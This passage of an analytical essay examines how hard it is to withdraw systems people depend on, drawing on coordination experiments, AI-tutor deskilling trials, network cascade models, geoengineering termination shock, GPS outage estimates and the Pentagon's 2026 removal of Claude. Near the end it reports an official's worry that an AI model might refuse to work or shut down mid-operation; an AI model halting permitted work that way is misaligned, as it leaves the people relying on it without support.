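These results count against the idea that an early lead is enough to trap people, but the payoffs made escape unusually easy. In one version, after access fees, each person earned 9 points a round if everybody was on the better platform and 7 if everybody was on the worse one. A person who left the worse platform alone earned only 1, but a buyer and a seller who left together still earned 7 each, so half the market could try the better platform without losing anything. Leaving would be harder if the first pair to leave lost points.

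Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway and got almost the same result with the original payoffs. They then changed one payoff, so that someone who stayed on the inferior platform after the only competitor of the same type had left could earn 19 points instead of 8. Economic theory gives no obvious reason for this to matter, because the larger profit disappears as soon as anyone responds to it. Yet the better platform's share fell from over 80% to under 30% in the last ten rounds of that version.

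The change did not produce lock-in either. Students switched platforms in 27% of rounds, compared with 4% under the original payoffs, and they rarely all settled on the inferior platform. So the experiment shows how easily coordination can break down, but not that people will become stuck with a bad standard.

Heggedal and Helland found some advantage for the platform that came first. When the inferior platform came first, students were later about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the altered payoffs and about 9 points less likely under the original payoffs, though the second estimate is more uncertain. Both effects are far smaller than the complete lock-in in Arthur's model.

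One reason may be that past use did not make a platform more valuable in the experiment, where it was worth the same after five rounds as in the first. Bozzo (2009) objected in a blog post that the payoffs in *The Quest for QWERTY* left out some sources of increasing returns, such as learning by doing and the products developed around a platform. Bozzo suggests that payoffs like Arthur's could produce lock-in quickly enough for an experiment. Such an experiment would test how strong the feedback has to be before people fail to escape, which would be more informative than testing again whether they can.

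### Taking the AI tutor away

Nobody in the coordination experiments lost a skill, but a field experiment in Turkey examined what happens to people's abilities when help disappears. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the experiment, which involved nearly a thousand high school students. Some practised mathematics with an AI tutor based on GPT-4, and others practised without AI. They all then took a test without AI.

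Students using a version of the tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give answers did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on the test. Another version gave hints and withheld the answers. Students using it did 127% better in practice, and KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did about as well on the test as those without AI.

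| | **Practice, with any AI help** | **Test, without AI** |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 30 | 30 |
| **Tutor that gave answers** | 44 | 25 |
| **Tutor that gave hints** | 68 | 30 |

The table applies the reported percentages to an invented starting mark of 30 out of 100. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would think both tutors had worked, because good performance with a tool is a poor guide to how well students work without it. The test also shows that using AI did not have to create dependence, since a different design prevented most of the harm. However, the students with the safer tutor gained nothing lasting, even though their practice marks were much better.

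Bastani and colleagues measured students' failure to learn a skill rather than the loss of one they already had. A student who never learned to solve an equation resembles a new employee who has only used the automated system, whereas an experienced worker who is out of practice might recover in a week. The experiment does not show how long the students would have needed to catch up, which would matter more for irreversibility than their marks on the first day.

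*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. This is some evidence that the Turkish result is not peculiar to GPT-4. But both models are now several generations old, and a system that can do a whole assignment may leave students with less practice than one that makes mistakes they have to catch.

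Newer trials have found similar results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January 2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it do the task for them.

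Liu and colleagues reported trials with over 1,200 people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026). After about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as fractions and reading comprehension, people did worse on their own and were more likely to give up. Ten minutes seems too short to forget a skill, so a change in effort or expectations is a more likely cause, and it could fade just as quickly. FutureEd describes another working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), which had not yet been peer reviewed, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

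These trials support the claim that a tool that works well can leave people less able to manage without it, which is one step in the argument about fallback decay. They do not show that an institution would be unable to retrain its staff. To test that, researchers would need to withhold the AI for weeks or months, measure how quickly people caught up, and record what the training cost.

### Two networks that need each other

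A person without AI can at least try to do the job, but a power station may be unable to run at all without its control computer, which in turn needs electricity. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way. They were partly inspired by the 2003 blackout in Italy, where power failures disabled communication equipment that helped control the power stations.

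In their model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the largest surviving part of its own network. Suppose there are six power stations and six computers, each station paired with the computer of the same number. The stations form a line in the order 1–4–2–5–3–6, and the computers in the order 2–3–1–4–5–6.

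1. Station 1 breaks. It was at the end of its line, so the other five stations are still connected.
2. Computer 1 loses power. It was in the middle of its line, so computers 2 and 3 are cut off from the larger group of 4, 5 and 6, and stop working.
3. Stations 2 and 3 lose their computers and shut down.
4. Stations 4, 5 and 6 no longer have any working neighbours. The whole network has fallen apart.

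Losing station 1 would have done little harm if the stations had not needed the computers. Interdependence also makes large random networks more fragile. If each node has four links on average, a single network keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes have been removed at random. Two interdependent networks of this kind collapse abruptly after losing about 39%.

This cascade begins with a component failure, so it contrasts with systemic irreversibility. But it would be the same if somebody switched off station 1 on purpose. Such a model could therefore help planners identify which parts they can safely withdraw first. It cannot show whether they could rebuild the old arrangement afterwards, because nodes in the model never recover.

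The model also assumes that every node depends completely on its partner. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) later let some nodes work independently, like a hospital with its own generator, and found that weakening the connection between the networks enough turned the sudden collapse into a gradual decline. Fallbacks such as the generator can protect more than their owners, because each node that keeps working may help its neighbours keep working.

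#### Why repairing the parts may not be enough

Majdandzic and colleagues added recovery in *Spontaneous Recovery in Dynamical Networks* (2014). In their model, nodes break down for internal reasons and recover after a while. A node may also fail because too few of its neighbours are working. Over a range of breakdown rates, the network can be mostly working or mostly failed, depending on its history.

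This produces hysteresis. As the breakdown rate rises, the network stays mostly active until the rate passes a threshold and the network collapses. Returning the rate to its previous level does not revive the network, because each repaired node is surrounded by failed ones and is likely to fail again. The rate has to fall much further before the repairs can spread. In a small network, chance can also switch the whole system between the two states, so it may recover from a collapse without intervention.

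This is more relevant than the cascade to whether people can return to an earlier arrangement, because a fallback can also be a network. For a town to revive cash, its shops need customers who carry it, banks that accept deposits and firms that transport it. A shop that starts taking cash again may soon stop if the bank branch is still closed. Spending money to restore cash at 30 shops one at a time might achieve less than restoring it at ten shops, a bank and a delivery route together.

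In *Multiple Tipping Points and Optimal Repairing in Interacting Networks* (2016), Majdandzic and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of repair that would restore two such networks. The best plan depended on how damaged each network was. It often involved bringing the pair to a "triple point", a combination of breakdown rates where three different states of the system meet. Repairing whichever network looks worse can therefore take more repair than necessary to restore both.

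The researchers compared the model's sudden changes of state with data from financial markets and found a similar pattern. This is some evidence that the model describes real behaviour, but other processes can also make markets change suddenly. A government can't use the model to work out how much repair its payment system needs unless somebody measures how often real parts break down and how many working neighbours each one requires.

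### Stopping solar geoengineering

One proposed form of *solar geoengineering* is the clearest modelled example of something that would be easy to stop but harmful to stop suddenly. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so operators would have to keep replacing them. Operators could stop the programme just by grounding the aircraft.

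Carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer than the droplets do. If emissions continued while the droplets hid their effect, ceasing to add droplets would release the hidden warming quickly. Researchers call this *termination shock*. *Transient Climate–Carbon Simulations of Planetary Geoengineering* (Matthews and Caldeira, 2007) found that the planet could warm up to 20 times faster than it was warming at the time, or by roughly 4°C a decade in the worst case.

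Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013) compared 11 climate models in *The Impact of Abrupt Suspension of Solar Radiation Management*. In each, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, while a reduction in sunlight cancelled the warming for 50 years. By then, carbon dioxide was about 64% above its starting level. When the reduction in sunlight ended, every model showed rapid warming, more rain and less sea ice, although many regional effects differed between models.

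No equipment has to fail in these simulations. The obstacle is largely systemic, because the operators could stop without causing a shock if greenhouse gases had already fallen enough to make the cooling unnecessary. Each year of emissions without such a reduction makes a sudden stop more harmful, much as each technician's retirement made it more expensive for the three sectors to leave. The long life of carbon dioxide also creates a technical obstacle, since removing it takes time even if everyone wants to do it.

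Parker and Irvine (2018) argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that many discussions had considered how bad a termination shock would be without asking how likely it was. A shock would occur only if the cooling was large, the operators stopped abruptly, and nobody restarted the programme before most of the droplets had fallen out. Governments would therefore have some months to respond. Parker and Irvine thought the programme could survive all but the most extreme disasters if several powerful countries supported it and kept spare equipment.

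Operators could also reduce the cooling slowly. If they were offsetting 1°C of warming and phased out the cooling evenly over 50 years, this would add an extra 0.2°C a decade. People and ecosystems would still have to adapt to the full degree, but they would have much more time. Governments could avoid some of that warming if they also removed carbon dioxide.

Spare aircraft make an interruption less likely, but using them is only substitution, whereas a gradual phase-out leads to exit. A government with a reliable backup may even feel less pressure to reduce the emissions that make the backup necessary.

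In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) later examined extreme disasters more closely and described termination as a latent risk, one that does no harm until another event triggers it. A nuclear war might destroy the aircraft, the spare equipment and the institutions needed to restart the programme, leaving survivors to face rapid warming as well. Parker and Irvine's precautions reduce the chance of a shock from smaller disruptions but do little in such a case. The remaining risk depends largely on how much warming the programme is masking when the disaster occurs.

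Climate models have better evidence behind them than models of institutions, because volcanic eruptions have shown that reflective droplets cool the planet and that the cooling fades once they fall out of the air. But nobody has run a geoengineering programme for 50 years. The models can estimate how quickly the planet would warm if governments stopped the programme, but not whether governments would maintain it through a war or an election.

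### From small groups to a country

The coordination experiments used groups of 2 to 27 people, while a national payment system has millions of users. Agreement was much harder in larger groups when one person could spoil it, but a country can also coordinate through institutions. Parliaments can pass laws, banks can sign contracts, and a few large companies can speak for most of an industry. Researchers often leave these institutions out so that they can study coordination without them. Their results are best read as estimates of how hard a problem the institutions have to solve.

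The people who choose in an experiment also bear the consequences. Each student gained or lost a few dollars and could usually try a different choice in the next round. But when a bank closes its last branch in a village, its managers may save money while the residents lose their only place to deposit cash. An experiment with identical players could make reversing a change look easier than it is, because it leaves out the people who profit from keeping things as they are.

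Time is harder to compress. An economist can simulate a monthly decision with one click, but participants don't have a month to forget how to do a job. Most of the coordination sessions lasted under two hours, and even the AI trials were short compared with a career. Over 20 years, fallback decay might be slower than these results suggest, because people keep some skills for life, or it might be more serious, because those who could teach the skills will have retired.

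Network models can cover long periods, but the simplest ones apply the same rules to every node. A real grid operator can disconnect some customers to protect the rest, and staff can sometimes run equipment by hand. Leaving out these responses makes a system look more fragile than it is. But a model that includes only electricity and computers also leaves out the fuel deliveries, spare parts and wages that both need, and a lack of any of these could slow recovery.

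Researchers could fill some of these gaps with longer trials in working organisations. One trial could randomly assign half of a group of offices to work without their main software for one day a month, with precautions to protect the public. After two years, all the offices would work without it for a week. The difference in output between the two groups would show how much the monthly practice had preserved the ability to work without the software, and researchers could also measure what the practice days cost.

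## Measured dependence in working systems

A trial like that would measure dependence directly, but few organisations would volunteer for it. A rougher measure needs only estimates of how much users would lose each day without the arrangement and how many days it would take to get a fallback working. Multiplying the two gives the total loss from a sudden withdrawal.

Suppose a city would lose £2 million a day without its card network. A six-hour outage would cost it £0.5 million. If the operator withdrew the network permanently and shops needed 30 days to set up another way to take payments, the city would lose £60 million, or 120 times as much. Outage records therefore understate the cost of abandoning the network, because an outage lasts only until engineers repair the existing system, not until someone builds a replacement.

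How much people use a system is a poor guide to what its withdrawal would cost them. Suppose two law firms each translate 500 pages a day with the same AI system, so a survey of AI use would not distinguish them. Each would lose £10,000 a day without translations. One still employs translators who could take over the next day, so a withdrawal would cost it about £10,000. The other would need 120 days to hire translators, so it would lose £1.2 million.

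The measure has limits. With a year's notice, the second firm could hire translators before it switched the system off, and its main cost would be their wages. The measure also leaves out any losses after the fallback starts working, although the fallback may cost more to run for years. And the daily loss usually varies.

### Thirty days without GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the closest real counterpart to the timing signal in the earlier three-sector example, except that the American government runs it and charges nothing. Its satellites carry atomic clocks. Drivers and ship crews use the signals to find their position, while phone networks, stock exchanges and power companies use them to tell the time.

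In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimated that an unexpected 30-day outage would cost the American private sector $30.3 billion, with a range of $16 billion to $35 billion. They did the study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and drew on nearly 200 experts. Their estimate rises to $45.4 billion for an outage during spring planting, because many large farms would struggle to operate GPS-guided machinery. They recommend treating these figures as a rough order of magnitude.

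They also assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese satellite systems would stop working. The estimate is therefore closer to the cost of doing without satellite navigation than to the cost of switching to another system, since many devices can already receive signals from more than one.

| | **Benefit of GPS, 1984–2017** | **Loss in a 30-day outage** | **Main fallback** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finance** | Negligible | Negligible | Atomic clocks on site |
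| **Electricity** | $15.7 billion | $0.3 billion | Older monitoring equipment |
| **Telecommunications** | $686 billion | $9.8 billion | Backup clocks, many good for about a day |
| **Shipping, ports and boating** | Negligible | $10.4 billion | Manual methods that may be out of use |

Finance and electricity use GPS every day but would lose little without it. American rules require stock market clocks to be accurate only to within 50 milliseconds, while GPS is accurate to nanoseconds. Most exchanges and large trading firms have their own atomic clocks, and the experts O'Connor and colleagues interviewed agreed that these would last 30 days without GPS. Financial firms worry more about a fake signal than a lost one, because they might not notice the fake.

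Power companies use GPS to compare conditions at distant points on the grid at the same instant, which helps them find faults. At the time of the 2019 study, they did not use these measurements to control the grid in real time, so the experts expected that losing GPS would slow repairs but cause no sudden blackouts. They also thought timing could become critical to the grid within five to ten years, so the study's low figure for electricity may already be out of date.

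GPS brought almost no measurable benefit to shipping because mariners already had Loran, a navigation system that used radio transmitters on the ground. The United States turned Loran off in 2010 because GPS had made it seem unnecessary. With Loran gone, a GPS outage would now cost ports about $6.7 billion and recreational boating $3.3 billion.

This is strong evidence that fallback decay can happen while everything works, although the estimated size of the loss is based on expert judgement. It also shows why the benefit of GPS differs from dependence on it. Economists estimate the benefit by comparing GPS with what people would otherwise have used, but to estimate dependence they have to compare it with what people could use now.

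#### Why the thirtieth day costs more than the first

Mobile phone networks need precise timing so that a call can pass from one mast to the next. Most masts have a backup clock that keeps good enough time for about a day. After that, calls start to drop when people move around, and data speeds fall.

O'Connor and colleagues put the loss at $37 million on the first day, $152 million on the third and $431 million on the thirtieth. Their estimate for the month is nearly nine times the $1.1 billion given by multiplying the first day's loss by 30. The daily loss changes so much that each day has to be estimated separately and then added to the total.

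Ports follow the reverse pattern. In slides on the same study, O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) expect the worst disruption in the first few days, when some ports might come to a standstill. Staff would gradually find ways to work without GPS, although a backlog of containers would keep growing. Observers of a one-day outage could therefore overestimate a port's dependence on GPS and underestimate a phone network's.

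The telecommunications estimate is particularly uncertain, ranging from $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion. It averages the opinions of seven experts, one of whom thought mobile networks would fail completely after about two weeks, while several others thought some service would survive the month. No current employee of a network operator agreed to an interview.

Some losses may also be missing because the sectors depend on each other. The study's estimate of $4.1 billion in losses to delivery companies and other vehicle fleets leaves out the effect of losing the mobile service that connects drivers to dispatchers. As in the models of interdependent networks, a delivery company with good paper maps could still struggle to operate if its drivers' phones stopped working.

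#### How long would a replacement take?

The US Department of Commerce chose the 30-day period, and nobody knows whether an outage could last that long. O'Connor and colleagues estimated the daily loss but not how many days it would take to build an alternative, and the dependence measure requires both.

If a replacement took five years, phone companies would buy better clocks and ports would change their procedures long before it was ready. It would therefore be a mistake to add $1 billion for each further day, which would give a total of about $1.8 trillion. O'Connor and Gallaher explicitly leave such longer-term responses out of their estimate.

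Other published figures are higher. Adtran's *Counting the cost of GPS vulnerability* cites a study by the consulting firm Brattle Group that put the worst case at $58.2 billion for a month. Adtran sells timing equipment, so it has an interest in high estimates. In *GNSS The Hidden Load Bearer*, Parolini cites the two studies for figures of $1.6 billion for one day and $12.2 billion for seven, and treats both as lower bounds. He thinks such studies understate the loss because they value the products and services that use the signal, not the signal itself.

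Parolini also quotes an objection by Dana Goward, who campaigns for a backup to GPS. A loss of $1 billion a day is less than 1.7% of American GDP, which Parolini finds hard to reconcile with the claim that GPS is a single point of failure for nearly all critical infrastructure. The estimate could be too low, but the claim could also be exaggerated, since exchanges with atomic clocks and power companies with older equipment would not all fail if the satellites did.

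*The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* (O'Connor, 2025) covers the same period as the earlier study, 1984 to 2017, so its later publication date does not necessarily mean it contains a new measurement. A study written in 2021 for the UK government valued the benefits of satellite navigation to Britain at £13.6 billion a year, or about £37 million a day. The history of Loran shows why the daily figure is not an estimate of what Britain would lose each day in an outage.

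### Two outages that ended in repair

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. The software tried to read a 21st value from a list that held only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but including many in airlines, hospitals and banks.

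CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of the affected software to come back online.

After the faulty update, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million over five days. Other large American airlines recovered sooner. The same update could therefore cause very different losses at different airlines, depending on their other systems and how quickly their staff could restore them.

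The outage of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, on 20 October 2025 also began with a small software fault. Two copies of a program that manages internet addresses interfered with each other and left an important database service in northern Virginia without an address. Banks, games and messaging apps stopped working properly, including some used thousands of miles away. Engineers restored the database in about three hours, but other services had developed their own problems, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

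In both cases, people suffered when a component failed, engineers repaired it, and the customers went back to the same suppliers. CrowdStrike reported that it kept 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, excluding extra purchases, in the quarter that ended in October 2024. Amazon reported that its cloud revenue was 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

These figures show that the dependence remained after the repairs, but not that customers were trapped. Many may have thought the service was good enough to put up with a rare failure, and CrowdStrike offered customers concessions. To tell whether customers were trapped, we would need to know how many wanted to leave, how long a move would have taken and what they would have lost in the meantime, and we can't learn any of this from the repair times of ten days and 15 hours.

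### Cloud and AI suppliers in finance

Financial regulators know more about which suppliers banks use than about how long banks could manage without them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that three-quarters already used AI. The three outside suppliers named most often in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud services, 44% for AI models and 33% for data.

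These percentages count names in a survey, so a small experiment may count as much as a system a whole bank relies on. Firms rated 62% of their AI uses as having low importance and only 16% as having high importance. The survey found heavy concentration, but much of it may have been in work that firms could easily stop.

In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, identified reliance on a few outside suppliers as a vulnerability. It also found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring this reliance and lacked good data.

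Concentration matters partly because it affects how easily a supplier can be replaced. If one bank leaves its cloud supplier, another supplier can probably take it on. But if the largest supplier disappeared, hundreds of banks would need a new one in the same week, and the remaining suppliers might not have enough computers or engineers. A bank that completed a test move in ten days can't assume a real one would take ten days when other banks are moving too.

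Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that banks and their supervisors are likely to use the same few AI models, because very few companies can afford to build the best ones. Banks could instead run open models, which anybody can download, but he points out that developers train these on much the same data. Changing supplier might therefore leave a bank with the same blind spots. A supervisor using the same models could miss the same dangers as the banks and then take their agreement as evidence that nothing was wrong.

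Danielsson argues about where finance is heading and does not measure how many institutions use each model. He mentions one exception among the authorities, the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model. His argument suggests that regulators could measure whether a supervisor can still assess a bank without the AI system the bank uses. If the supervisor can't, human supervision is a weaker fallback than it appears.

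Danielsson also argues that the damage from a disruption depends on the state of the financial system when it happens. A payment failure is a nuisance on a calm day, but on 16 March 2020, when investors were rushing for cash at the start of the pandemic, people might have taken a missing payment as a sign that the bank was going bust.

If one day in a thousand is a crisis, a bank that has had 50 outages on random days has about a 95% chance of never having had one during a crisis. Its managers could have a long and accurate record of what outages cost on ordinary days and still not know what one would cost in a crisis. They might also be using AI to manage the bank's cash when the crisis comes, since Danielsson says the departments that do this are among the largest users of AI in banks. He expects AI to be least reliable in a rare crisis, because it has so few examples to learn from.

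#### What the law counts

European Union law tries to identify technologies that could cause widespread harm, but its thresholds mostly measure size. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, explain that the AI Act presumes an AI model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

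Neither number indicates how long users would need to replace the service. A large model may have few important uses, and a water company may depend on a small one. Hacker and colleagues make a similar criticism of the AI Act's threshold, and emphasise that hundreds of applications can rely on one model. An error in that model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. They are mainly concerned with failures that spread, but the same reliance would make a working model harder to withdraw.

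The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to measuring dependence. It requires firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function, by moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house. A written plan may be too optimistic. If a bank moved one real service to its fallback for a weekend, it would learn how long the move took and which staff no longer knew what to do.

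### Do experienced doctors lose a skill?

The Turkish experiment left open whether AI weakens skills that people already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect among doctors and published their results as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

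If AI caused the whole drop, the fallback worked about 79% as well as before. A hospital that withdrew AI and performed 1,000 colonoscopies a month would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients a month than the same doctors once did. The total would be about 30 patients if the doctors recovered their skill in two weeks and 720 if they took a year. The researchers did not measure recovery time, which is the more important half of the dependence measure.

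There are also good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. The researchers did not randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, so any other change between the two periods could have affected the results. The centres also became much busier, with 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more.

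The results with AI add to this doubt. In the second period, doctors who used AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before AI arrived. Since randomised trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more adenomas, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less attentive even when the AI was on.

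The study is therefore a good reason to run a randomised withdrawal trial, but weak evidence about how much skill doctors lose.

### What surveys of AI adoption measure

Surveys show that AI use is spreading steadily. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to the end of July 2026 (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reports faster growth among large companies. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own, rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

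The two surveys measure different things, so the gap between 22% and 40% does not show a trend. The Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes about any recent use, so a shop owner who asked a chatbot to write an advertisement can answer yes. McKinsey's figure covers a particular kind of AI in large companies. Neither survey measures how many firms could go back to doing the work without AI.

McKinsey also found that only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. The other 63% may still find it hard to give up. Mariners, for example, gained little from GPS but would lose a great deal without it. Similarly, if a company replaces its customer service staff with an AI system of the same cost and quality, its profit will not change, but it will have nobody to answer the phone if it switches the system off.

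Competition between AI developers gives the companies that use their models some protection. In 2026 comparisons of leading models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the lead changes hands often. A company that dislikes its supplier can therefore probably find another model that is about as good, and may be able to switch to it. Switching could still be expensive, because the company may have to rewrite its instructions, test the new model and renegotiate contracts.

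Frequent changes in which supplier leads the market also don't show whether companies could stop using AI. A company could change its AI supplier every six months for ten years while the last employees who knew how to do the work by hand retired. Researchers would learn more by asking each company how long it would need to resume its most important AI-assisted task without any AI, what it would lose each day until then, and when it last tried doing the task that way.

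## Removing a supplier that works: Claude at the Pentagon and Huawei in telecom networks

Companies usually change AI suppliers to get a better product or a lower price, but a government may order a change for other reasons while the old product still works. In 2026 the United States told its military to stop using Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Since 2020 the United States, Britain and Germany have told phone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. Neither product had broken down, so these removals test how hard it is to remove a working supplier that customers depend on.

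### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic became the first AI company to win approval for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude summarised intelligence reports and looked for patterns in them. Analysts could use it through Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In February 2026 Claude was still the only model on classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Staff could use OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok only on unclassified systems.

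Pentagon leaders seem to have noticed this dependence almost by accident. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports the recollections of Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in a raid in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic says the question was routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the software might refuse to work in the next operation. Although Claude had not failed, he warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the department had no alternative.

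The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and argued that a supplier should not put itself in the chain of command by restricting a critical capability. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It said these limits applied to broad areas of use and did not interfere with operational decisions.

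| **Date in 2026** | **Event** |
|---|---|
| **27 February** | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gives the Pentagon six months. Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk |
| **3 to 5 March** | Hegseth makes the formal designation, and the Pentagon announces it |
| **6 March** | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
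| **1 May** | The Pentagon signs agreements with seven other technology companies |
| **27 August** | A judge in California strikes down one of two designations |
| **25 September** | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other |
| **5 October** | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Reports give different dates for the designation because the process took several days. Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March and the company received notice on 4 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon issued its public statement on 5 March, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

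The memo of 6 March also covered contractors' work for the department. Under its exemption rule, quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a unit could apply to keep Claude only for a critical activity "where no viable alternative exists", and had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The Pentagon therefore allowed for the possibility that it couldn't replace Claude everywhere in time.

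Anthropic sued, and the case went to two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers, but found that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). In September, the appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and repeated Hegseth's warning that overly constrained AI models could shut down unexpectedly during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

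The legal dispute was still open in November. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would rehear it. A ruling on whether the Pentagon acted lawfully will not determine how well the Pentagon can work without Claude.

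### What made Claude hard to replace

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The difficulties came from what people had built around Claude and learned about it.

Security approval was the first of these. The Pentagon has to check new software before it can handle classified information, and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a report carried by Military Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The department sets many of these rules itself, so it can shorten the process if it accepts more risk.

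Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven. Two people familiar with the platform told Reuters that it contained many prompts and workflows developers had created with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so a team has to test each step again even if the new model is just as good. Other developers stood to lose AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

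Staff then had to learn what mistakes the new models make. Analysts might know from experience that the old model often confuses places with similar names but rarely misreads a number, so they check the names and trust the numbers. If the new model has the opposite weakness, analysts who keep this habit will miss its mistakes. Kahn worried about this early period, and *Scientific American* points out that it would affect the most skilled users most, because they had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's faults best.

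Some users delayed. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the change while they continued to build workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay because an agreement with Anthropic seemed likely before the deadline. Waiting can be sensible. If rebuilding a workflow takes ten weeks and there is an even chance that the government will cancel the order, waiting saves five weeks of work on average. But if every team waits and the order stands, few replacements will be ready by the deadline.

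Delay is weak evidence of dependence, because people also put off giving up things they merely prefer. One contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. An official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Hegseth could order everyone to move at once, so the Pentagon did not face a coordination barrier, but it still had to persuade people that the order would last.

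### How the forecasts compare with the outcome

In February, sources told Defense One that the military might need three months or longer to have a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks again (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). A senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. In March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take over a month just to start moving from the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

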